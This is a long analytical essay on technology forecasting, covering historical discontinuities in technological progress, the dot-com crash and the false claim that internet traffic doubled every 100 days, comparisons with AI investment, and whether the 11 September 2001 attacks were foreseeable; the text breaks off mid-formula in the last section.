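| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
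| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun (German artillery, First World War) | Altitude reached | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the project, Grace (2020) writes that she would not be surprised if more work changed this list by one or two events, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

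The selection of trends is a bigger problem than errors in the list. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. It then investigated those that seemed likely to contain jumps and for which it could find data. It therefore treats its percentages as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Even that bound could be too low, because the researchers looked at some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. The method counts only upward breaks, so the percentages don't measure how often trends collapse.

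### Two yearly rates from the same jumps

AI Impacts gives two estimates of the yearly rate of large robust jumps, 0.1% and 0.02%. The 0.1% figure is the mean of the trends' individual rates, so a trend with a century of data counts as much as one with ten thousand years. The 0.02% figure is the total number of jumps divided by the total number of years across all trends.

Averaging the jump rates of individual trends can give a very different result from pooling their years. Suppose one trend covers 100 years and has one jump, while another covers 9,900 years and has none. Their rates are 1% and 0% per year, with a mean of 0.5%. Pooling the years gives one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% per year.

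In the real data, 14 jumps at a rate of 0.02% a year imply about 70,000 years of records. Three of the trends are records for tall structures that start some seven thousand years before the Pyramid of Djoser, so they could supply about half of those years. AI Impacts warns that early periods like this, with poor data, heavily influence the pooled rate. The 0.1% figure is probably the better guide for a modern technology, but a large jump within thirty years is unlikely at either rate (about 3% at 0.1% a year and 0.6% at 0.02%).

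Most of the jumps happened after 1800, perhaps only because the data are better. The rate has not obviously risen since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of any size, seven had happened by 1960.

### Nuclear weapons and new physics

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match the explosion from one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had a rating of about 4,500. At the old pace, the rating doubled roughly every 500 years, so going from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about eleven doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using its own data points, estimates about 7,000 years. Its estimate is still more than 3,000 years if it assumes a linear trend or leaves out early gunpowder, so the jump is large under all of these assumptions.

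AI Impacts thinks the jump happened because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. It considers this a more direct cause than the one people often give, which is that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to work at all. A forecaster could not have worked out from the history of chemical explosives how large the energy difference was, or that anyone would learn to exploit it.

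In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts notes that physicists did not generally think nuclear weapons were possible a few years before the first bombs. The United States started trying to build them almost as soon as it realized it could. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that they were already worth building when people discovered them. There was no long period of small investments and weak early versions, where a forecaster would normally look for a trend.

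### Transatlantic flight and missiles

Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic, and their speed had been rising gradually for about eighty years. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years before they could fly far enough to make the crossing. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the aircraft could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump. But early aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing needed a range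 of about 1,600 miles.

With missiles, physics made the jump almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If it launches at 45 degrees, and we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the range is

range = 2v²/g

where v is its horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the first intercontinental missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots to avoid a jump of more than a century. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometers. Even the shortest crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The first missile that could cross the Atlantic at all therefore had to be far faster than any aircraft that had done it. The Soviet R-7, which made its first successful test in 1957, probably traveled at about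 10,000 knots.

Someone extrapolating the Atlantic speed record would have missed both jumps. But improvements in the range and speed of aircraft were publicly known, and a forecaster could have asked when aircraft would be able to fly 1,600 miles and how fast they would be by then. Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the missile jump in the same way. She is judging with hindsight and doesn't name anyone who predicted it at the time. Still, her argument suggests that a forecaster should also track technologies that don't yet hold the record but are improving faster than the one that does.

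### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

In 1858 the British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a steamship with about six times the volume of its largest rival. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it based the trend on the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is a reasonable substitute, because three years before the launch the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship.

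However, an exponential curve fits the warships poorly. Their cargo capacity T followed something closer to a hyperbola:

T = (1 / (c·year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants estimated from the data. On this curve, 1/T³ falls in a straight line, and T becomes infinite when 1/T³ reaches zero, which happens in about 1869 for the warships. Any ship launched in 1858, however large, could therefore be at most about 11 years ahead of the trend, because the curve passes every finite size by 1869. The Great Eastern's lead shrinks from about 400 years to 11 for cargo capacity and 13 for weight.

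The hyperbola was also wrong, since it implied infinitely large ships in 1869, so it doesn't show that there was no real jump. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cables, including the second transatlantic one. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899, and by 1901 other ships had passed it in both length and gross tonnage. A forecaster using the hyperbola would have expected ships of that size about thirty years too early, while one using the exponential would have expected them in the 2270s, more than three and a half centuries too late.

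### Famous inventions that caused no large jump

Several inventions with a reputation for changing everything did not produce a clear jump in the measures that AI Impacts checked.

- **The printing press.** Book production in Western Europe was above its trend afterwards, but not by much more than in some nearby centuries. The growth rate changed more clearly, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.
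- **Penicillin.** American deaths from syphilis fell sharply around the time of its introduction, but never got more than ten years ahead of the trend. The fastest fall began slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely. The previous drug was unpleasant to take but seems to have worked almost as well.
- **Eli Whitney's cotton gin.** It probably put the amount of cotton ginned per worker 10 to 25 years ahead, but the trend is too noisy for this to count as robust. American cotton production was already growing just as fast before it.
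- **AlexNet.** This neural network made an important advance in image recognition in 2012, but was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in competition results.

An invention can be very important without causing a jump if it continues fast progress already under way or improves a different measure. AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years' progress in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, though two AI trends are too few to settle whether AI will advance in jumps.

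Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, than in other measures. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each (including jumps that were not robust), compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Sometimes a jump happened because someone decided to pay for an extreme product. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Its payload was small and it could hit only a target the size of a city, but the German army accepted these limits because it wanted to frighten Parisians. An earlier army might have been able to build such a gun but seen no point in it.

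Irregular trends also seem more likely to jump. All ten of the trends that looked linear in some periods and exponential in others contained jumps, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one. A forecaster can check a trend's shape before extrapolating, although the difference may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring a jump against an unclear trend.

### Jumps and later changes of speed

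A jump may be the start of faster progress. Grace found at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. At most one of the 18 trends without jumps had a fairly sharp change in rate.

Progress in high-temperature superconductors both jumped and sped up. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found an unexpected material, a ceramic, that superconducted at around that temperature. The following year a related material reached more than 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. AI Impacts estimates that the average rate of progress rose from 0.41 kelvin a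 year to 5.7. Aircraft speed records changed in a similar way after a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a new record in 1956. That jump equalled only 19 years of progress, but the average rate rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year.

Grace calls her finding a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the link probably comes from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. If the superconductor record had started rising by 5.7 kelvin a year, with no extra leap, the first year would have brought nearly 14 years of progress at the old rate, and AI Impacts would have recorded a 13-year jump. So a large enough change of speed counts as a jump by itself, if the data are frequent enough to show it.

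Some jumps are also followed by long periods without further progress. Egyptian builders went from the Pyramid of Djoser to a height of 146.5 meters in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. After the Great Eastern, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A jump is a reason to take faster progress more seriously, but a forecaster who immediately extrapolates the new speed may still be badly wrong.

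### Smaller steps in ordinary technologies

Uneven progress seems to be normal at scales smaller than century-long jumps. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis published a study of 14 technologies from four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong's summary, performance rose in steps separated by periods of little improvement, rather than along a single S-curve.

In their own preprint from October 2026, M'Hamdi and Jeong find a similar pattern in electronic components. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that the top 1% of products had reached. They counted an advance whenever this level rose by more than a factor of about 1.26 between one usable year and the next. In the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 49 of the 63 episodes of advance (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. The share stayed between 72% and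 83% when they varied the threshold factor from 1.12 to 2.

These steps are far smaller than the jumps in AI Impacts' list. A capability that normally improves by 5% a year would improve by a factor of 1.26 in less than five years and by a factor of about 130 in a century. The study therefore shows that gains in components are bunched together, but it is not evidence that jumps equal to a century of progress are common.

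M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that in three-year periods beginning with an advance, the first observation accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. With perfectly even progress, it would account for a third. Their method produces some of the difference, because they started every period with an unusually large gain.

They then tested whether the steps were predictable. For 204 capabilities, they trained a statistical model on earlier years and used it to estimate the chance of an advance in a later year. The first version used four facts about the capability's history, such as how recently it had advanced. The second added twenty indicators of the market, including the mix of products on offer and competition between manufacturers. The additional data made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years. When the second version estimated the chance at between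 30% and 40%, advances followed 10% of the time.

The simpler version did not do well either. Its Brier score was 0.098, compared with 0.105 for the version with market data. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or 10.9%, and forecasting that probability every time would have scored 0.0975. A forecaster could not have known the exact rate in advance, but this is still a poor result for a model that used each capability's history. Prices and sales volumes, which M'Hamdi and Jeong did not have, might work better.

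Sood and Tellis had more encouraging results in earlier work with two statisticians. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) models progress as a series of steps and waits. The model predicted the performance of 25 technologies in six markets better than smooth curves such as the S-shaped Bass and Gompertz models did. Technologies facing more competitors improved in smaller steps with longer waits, and technologies with long average waits continued to improve in large steps. These findings don't necessarily contradict the results for electronic components, because Sood and colleagues predicted the performance of whole technologies, while M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict whether a particular specification would make a large gain in a particular year, which is probably much harder.

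Small steps matter less for long forecasts because many of them average out, and Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts worked reasonably well without modeling steps. Small steps matter much more for predicting the date of the next advance. Among the 21 capabilities for which M'Hamdi and Jeong had at least two complete waits between advances, the standard deviation of the waits averaged 79% of their mean. At that ratio, a forecaster who knows exactly that a capability advances once every five years on average would still typically misjudge the wait for the next advance by about four years.

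## What did the dot-com crash do to forecasts of internet growth?

The dot-com crash proved forecasts of share prices and telecom profits wrong, but the internet itself kept growing. Traffic on American networks roughly doubled in 2001, while internet shares were collapsing, and that was about the rate researchers had measured before the crash. The business plans that failed worst relied on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which companies and the US government had repeated for years.

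### Where the 100-day figure came from

The figure came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance links between networks). In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen reported that it first appeared formally in a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, which gave the figure twice. One passage credited UUNet and cited the Inktomi paper in a footnote, but the other presented the figure as fact. AP then opened its news story with the figure and attributed it to the government. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source behind the government reports that repeated it.

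The figure was still in use after share prices peaked in 2000. That autumn James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that fiber supply could not meet demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, repeated the claim in a book the same year.

Odlyzko (2010), a mathematician who had studied internet traffic at AT&T, wrote that when UUNet's executives described growth between 1997 and 2001, they were mostly talking about capacity, meaning how much data a network could carry, and only about UUNet's own network. At a 1998 conference, an engineer asked the UUNet executive John Sidgmore about traffic, and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing. At the end of 2000, O'Dell himself wrote in an email that traffic was doubling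 every year while capacity grew eightfold. But UUNet's chief operating officer did make a claim about usage of the whole internet, telling the Washington Post in September 2000 that it had doubled every three months for five years.

### A real burst of growth, extended too far

The correct growth rate was available well before the crash. In October 1998, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates traffic on American backbones in December of each year. The last column below shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from December 1996.

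| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | With doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 2,000 in three years, compared with a factor of 8 if it doubles every year. A company that used the 100-day figure to plan three years ahead would therefore have overestimated traffic by a factor of about 250.

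The estimates are rough because most internet providers did not publish their traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling each year, but even that would be only a 27-fold increase in three years.

The 100-day figure had once been about right. Traffic doubled every year from 1990 to 1994, when it reached 16.3 terabytes a month. It then grew 92-fold in two years, doubling about every 112 days. By 1997 it was doubling yearly again, though the burst had left it about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. Companies had mistaken a temporary jump in traffic for a lasting increase in its growth rate.

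Forecasters would have found this mistake hard to avoid by looking at the curve alone. AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two surprising readings in a row would not have helped, because 1995 and 1996 were both surprising. Asking what caused the burst of growth would have helped more. Dreazen attributes it to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which turned a network for academics into a consumer service, a change that could happen only once.

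Simple arithmetic would also have shown that traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have increased traffic almost 17 million-fold. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

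Traffic grew more slowly than capacity on the transatlantic links of two academic networks, although some people in the industry argued that a lack of capacity was holding back demand and that new links would fill as soon as they opened. Britain's network, JANET, doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998 and announced that usage had risen quickly, but its own statistics showed that traffic rose by less than a third in the days after the change. On the link of the Swiss network, SWITCH, traffic grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to 2001, while capacity grew by 165%.

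Engineers at the large networks generally knew by the late 1990s that internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days. When Odlyzko asked them in 2010 why they had not said so publicly, several mentioned loyalty to a small profession. The figure was also useful in budget arguments, since few people examine an expansion plan closely when demand seems to be growing that fast. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded the managers of AT&T's internet business to stop telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. Many of them seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year, which meant that its market share was doubling annually.

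### How the figure turned a glut into a shortage

In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko compares the growth of American long-distance capacity with the growth of demand. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the miles of fiber fivefold, and better equipment raised each strand's capacity 100-fold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold.

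Demand grew less than internet traffic because the internet was still a small part of the whole. At the end of 1997 it accounted for 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Voice calls accounted for 45% and were growing by 10%, while private business lines and similar services made up the other 45% and were growing by 40%. If we extend these rates for four years, total demand becomes

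0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 4.0

times its original level, which matches what happened. If the internet's 10% had instead doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and the 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. The same fiber could look like a shortage or an enormous glut, depending on one growth rate.

By 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of the fiber installed in the United States, and bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. Most of the long-haul carriers filed for bankruptcy. Many estimates of the money lost were around $1 trillion, according to an Economist article quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003).

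The telecom analyst Scott Cleland told PBS that the claim about traffic was the single number behind the internet bubble. I think this overstates its role. The claim explains the fiber glut well, but fast-growing traffic did not imply that a particular online shop would make money. Kevin Werbach, a former government telecom official, also pointed out that nobody had forced companies to build so many redundant networks.

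### What fell and what kept growing

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 78% from its peak close on 10 March 2000 to its low on 9 October 2002. It did not close above the old peak until 23 April 2015. The table compares the index with other measures of the internet boom. The investment figures are approximate totals from American industry associations, and the user figures are estimates from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.

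| Measure | Near the peak | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 5,049 (March 2000) | 1,114 (October 2002) |
| US telecom network investment | $118 billion (2000) | $57 billion (2003) |
| US venture capital investment | $105 billion (2000) | $20 billion (2003) |
| US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | 20,000–35,000 (December 2000) | 40,000–70,000 (December 2001) |
| Internet users worldwide | 400 million (2000) | 1 billion (2005) |
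| Top speed of Intel's Pentium 4 chips | 1.5 GHz (late 2000) | 3.4 GHz (early 2004) |

*Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002) gives the traffic estimate for 2001. Chip speeds stopped rising soon afterwards because faster chips produced too much heat, not because investors had lost money.

### How forecasts from the boom turned out

The forecasts that Margherio and colleagues collected in 1998 were much more accurate than the traffic figure they printed. Some experts expected a billion internet users by 2005, and there were about a billion that year. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, had thought it could happen as early as 2000.

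Online shopping grew slightly more slowly than forecast. In May 1997 the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that internet retailing could reach $115 billion between 2002 and 2005, reasoning that online sales might grow three to five times as fast as mail order had. Despite the crash, online retail sales passed that level in 2006 or 2007, according to US Census Bureau figures, only a year or two after the end of the forecast range. Forecasts of online trade between businesses are harder to check, because orders over private networks complicate the totals. The research firms Forrester and IDC predicted that such trade over the internet would reach $327 billion and $208.5 billion respectively in 2002.

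Other forecasts were much too low. In 1995 Forrester predicted 34.9 million internet users worldwide by 1998, according to Elon University's collection of early predictions, but there were already more than 100 million by the end of 1997. A year after its first report, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that electronic commerce had outgrown almost everyone's expectations.

The most famous failed forecast was about share prices. In their 1999 book *Dow 36,000*, James Glassman and Kevin Hassett argued that the Dow Jones index of large American companies, then a little over 10,000, could reach 36,000 within about three to five years. The index fell below 7,300 in 2002 and first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, about 17 years after the latest date they had suggested.

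Glassman and Hassett based their book on a theory of what shares should be worth, although *Generalizing from One Trend*, a blog post, treats it as an extrapolation of recent gains. They thought that shares were hardly riskier than bonds over long periods, and that investors would bid prices up to a new level once they realized this. The book is therefore better evidence against confident theories of share values than against extrapolating trends. A commenter on the post also made the good point that Glassman and Hassett's confidence was absurd, though their target was not.

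### Too little growth after the crash

Modis (2005) concluded in *The end of the internet rush* that the boom years of internet growth were over. He reasoned that natural growth in competition follows an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic. The share of people online was 68% in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world, and its growth was slowing everywhere. He expected significant growth outside the United States and Europe to take a couple of decades.

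The research firm Ipsos also found that internet growth had slowed. Its survey of 12 large markets showed that the online population grew by only 5% in 2005, after 20% in 2004, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Ipsos Global Internet Growth Slowed in 2005* (2006). Ipsos thought 2006 might be just as slow.

By the end of 2012, however, 2.5 billion people were online, or 35% of the world, according to the ITU data in Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014). Even if every European was online by then, about a quarter of the people outside Europe and the United States must have been too. That is three times the 8% that Modis started from seven and a half years earlier. His forecast was closer for the United States, where the share rose only to 81%.

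Asymco found that nearly all countries followed a similar, roughly logistic curve and differed mainly in when they started. Someone who combined the figures for a rich country near the top of its curve and a poor country near the bottom could easily have mistaken a pause between two waves of growth for a ceiling.

### Does the crash refute extrapolation?

Some writers use the crash as a warning against extrapolation in general. The Communications of the ACM column, for example, blames the crash on belief in a series of major predictions that never came true. Vanston gives a more cautious warning about trends whose driving forces are changing. This fits venture capital and share prices well, since they rose partly because investors expected them to keep rising.

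The other reading is that the crash refuted only the extrapolation of prices and of a false growth rate. A 1998 forecast by Coffman and Odlyzko supports this view: if growth continued at its current rates, data traffic in the United States would overtake voice traffic around 2002. At the end of 2000, American long-distance networks carried about 53,000 terabytes of voice a month. A year later the internet alone carried between 40,000 and 70,000, so the forecast was about right despite the crash.

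I find the second reading much more convincing, but it oversimplifies the mistake. Internet traffic did double about every 100 days in 1995 and 1996, but by 1997 it was growing more slowly. People who kept using the old rate were extrapolating blindly. Coffman and Odlyzko also extrapolated, but they used a longer record and checked it against many separate networks.

In 2001 they saw reasonable arguments that traffic would keep doubling every year for the rest of the decade, but by 2008 Odlyzko put growth at 50–60% a year. *How fast is Internet traffic growing?* (2008) objects that he looked only at public data. If growth had slowed that much, extrapolating from yearly doubling would by then have produced dates that were too early, but by far less than extrapolating from doubling every 100 days.

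Internet traffic could keep growing after investment collapsed because companies had already laid the fiber. Other technologies may not have this advantage. A technology that needs more spending for every further advance would be more exposed to a loss of funding.

### Perez's account of investment bubbles

The economist Carlota Perez expects crashes like this one midway through a technology's spread. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s, including railways and mass production. In the first half of each, which she calls installation, investors pour money into new companies and infrastructure until a financial frenzy ends in a crash. In the second half, deployment, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, using infrastructure the bubble helped pay for. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s is one of her examples.

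The internet after 2000 fits this pattern well. The pattern implies that a crash in share prices is weak evidence that the technology has failed, and could even come before its widest use. But five cases are very few, and Perez selected revolutions that had succeeded, so her list would omit a technology that attracted a bubble and then disappeared. Her account is also vague about dates. After the 2008 financial crisis, she treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one turning point, which suggests that someone living through the first crash could not have used her theory to date the start of deployment.

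### The comparison with AI investment

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that technology companies focused on AI looked especially expensive. It found that the American market was close to its dot-com peak on one measure, which compares share prices with long-run earnings.

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said that month that AI investment had increased by less than 0.4% of US economic output since 2022, compared with 1.2% in the dot-com era between 1995 and 2000. He also thought a crash would be less likely to damage the banks, because companies were not relying mainly on debt. Jerome Powell, then the chair of the US Federal Reserve, said the most highly valued AI companies had actual earnings, unlike many dot-com companies.

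The strongest evidence for real demand in 2025 was probably that Microsoft and other cloud companies reported having too little computing capacity for their customers. But a real shortage can be weak evidence of demand a few years later. O'Dell complained of a "capacity crunch" in 1997, and engineers later told Odlyzko that a lack of equipment had held back traffic that year, yet almost all the fiber was idle in 2002.

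The most worrying similarity between the AI and dot-com booms is that suppliers have helped pay for their own sales. In September 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. A forecaster who counts all such orders as independent demand could repeat the mistake of confusing UUNet's capacity with its traffic. AI chips also become outdated within several years, while fiber can remain usable for decades, so a glut of chips would leave later users with much less than a glut of fiber.

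## Could the attacks of 11 September 2001 have been forecast, and what did they change?

In early 2001 a forecaster could reasonably have expected a very deadly terrorist attack on the United States within a few decades, but had no good reason to pick that year. Official reports had warned of such an attack, and a few people in the government had described hijackers crashing an airliner into a building. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and transformed American policy. Their direct effect on technology trends was much smaller, and even air travel recovered to its old level within about four years.

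### Warnings of an attack on American soil

The best-known warning came from the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, called the Hart-Rudman Commission after its chairs, former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. The defense secretary set it up in 1998 to look 25 years ahead. Its first report, *New World Coming* (1999), concluded that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". Its last, *Road Map for National Security* (2001), published that January, called a direct attack on American soil likely within 25 years. It proposed a National Homeland Security Agency to combine the federal disaster agency with the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense* (2001) described both the warning and the proposal in April, five months before the attacks.

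The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* calls the commission's work arguably the most prophetic of several such warnings. This is a little generous, because terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, killing six people, and an American extremist had killed 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995. At a rate of two attacks per decade, the chance of at least one more in 25 years is over 99%. The commission's bolder claim was that many people might die. But it was wrong about the method. Its examples were a small group releasing genetically engineered germs in American cities, and a cyberattack on air traffic control while some 200 airliners were trying to land in fog.

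In a study of the commission, Ian Roxborough criticized its reasoning. According to the Office of Justice Programs' summary, he argued that the commission read social science very selectively and assumed, with little support, that globalization would make parts of the Third World reject Western culture intensely. The warning was still useful to anyone deciding whether to prepare for an attack. But if he is right, the commission's success on this point gives little reason to trust its other forecasts.

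### A threat that people had imagined

In *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its official 2004 report on the attacks, the 9/11 Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Part of the failure of imagination, it said, was that leaders had not grasped how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks.

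A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism adviser, described a school of thought that treated al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months. This was blind extrapolation, because even if the rate was accurate, terrorist attacks vary so much in size that an average from a few years is a poor guide to the worst one. Even Clarke, who was arguing that the danger was serious, asked his superiors to imagine hundreds of deaths rather than thousands. A few months earlier, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had made a similar mistake when he advised against planning around "catastrophic" terrorism because most terrorism was not like that. He was right about most attacks, but on 11 September al Qaeda killed about sixty times as many people as the total number of Americans it had killed before.

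Several people had also thought of the method:

- In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, probably to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower.
- The same year Tom Clancy published *Debt of Honor*, a thriller in which a pilot crashes a Boeing 747 into the US Capitol, as ASIS's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008) recalls. Clarke said he owed his concern about aircraft more to Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings.
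- In 1995 an accomplice of the man behind the 1993 bombing told Philippine authorities that the two had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.
- In 1998 American intelligence heard, but could not confirm, that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center.
- In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among the ways al Qaeda might use an aircraft. They thought it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not negotiate for the release of prisoners.
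- Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would hit the Pentagon. They dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

"Failure of imagination" is therefore a slightly misleading label, since the 9/11 Commission wrote that the possibility was "imaginable, and imagined". The larger failure came afterwards, when nobody at the Counterterrorist Center worked out what such a plot would need, above all a suicidal operative who could fly a large jet, and then asked agents to look for it. When the FBI reported suspicious flight students in July and August 2001, the warnings did not change. The Commission concluded that the government's methods for anticipating surprise attacks had not failed, because nobody had really tried them on this threat.

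Following up those reports might have given a few weeks' warning of the attacks, but it would not have let anyone predict their year back in 1999, when the Hart-Rudman Commission made its first forecast.

### Saffo, Taleb and hindsight bias

Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, argued in the Harvard Business Review in 2007 that the attacks had surprised people more than they should have. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Saffo, 2008) describes a forecaster's job as mapping a "cone of uncertainty", a range of possible outcomes that widens further into the future, and recommends using wild cards, or strange but possible events, to push out its edges. By 2001, a suicide hijacking was clearly possible enough to belong inside the cone.

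Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, used the attacks to make nearly the opposite point in *The Black Swan*, also published in 2007. He defines a black swan as an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact and seems explainable only afterwards. He argued that if the risk had been reasonably conceivable on 10 September, people would have taken precautions and the attacks would not have happened. The FAA's 1999 paper is strong evidence against this, because its analysts had conceived of the risk and the FAA still did not make airlines harden their cockpit doors. Taleb could reply that the analysts had not taken the idea seriously, but that would mean they misjudged a risk they had conceived of.

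Taleb's claim that people make such events look predictable in retrospect is better supported. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judged how likely each outcome had been. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34% on average. Those who read the same description but were told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Another group, told that the Gurkhas had won, gave a Gurkha victory a chance of about 38%, compared with about 21% among students who were not told the result.

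Documents written before the attacks partly avoid this problem, because what a 1999 paper says doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But investigators searched for warnings about hijacked aircraft because they already knew what had happened. To judge whether the FAA paper should have alarmed anyone, they would also have to count equally serious warnings that came to nothing. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands of warnings of terrorist threats, and probably hundreds of thousands. Saffo is right that a forecaster could have included this kind of attack, but that doesn't mean a reasonable person would have expected it.

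### The odds of an attack this deadly

One way to avoid hindsight is to estimate the probability of such an attack from the sizes of other attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They removed the attack on New York, which they counted as 2,749 deaths, and used the remaining data to estimate the probability of at least one attack of that size. The next largest attack had killed about 500 people.

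They needed a distribution with a heavy tail, meaning one in which extreme values are rare but not negligible. Their main choice was a power law. Among attacks that kill at least 10 people, the share that kill at least x is

share = (x/10)^(1−α)

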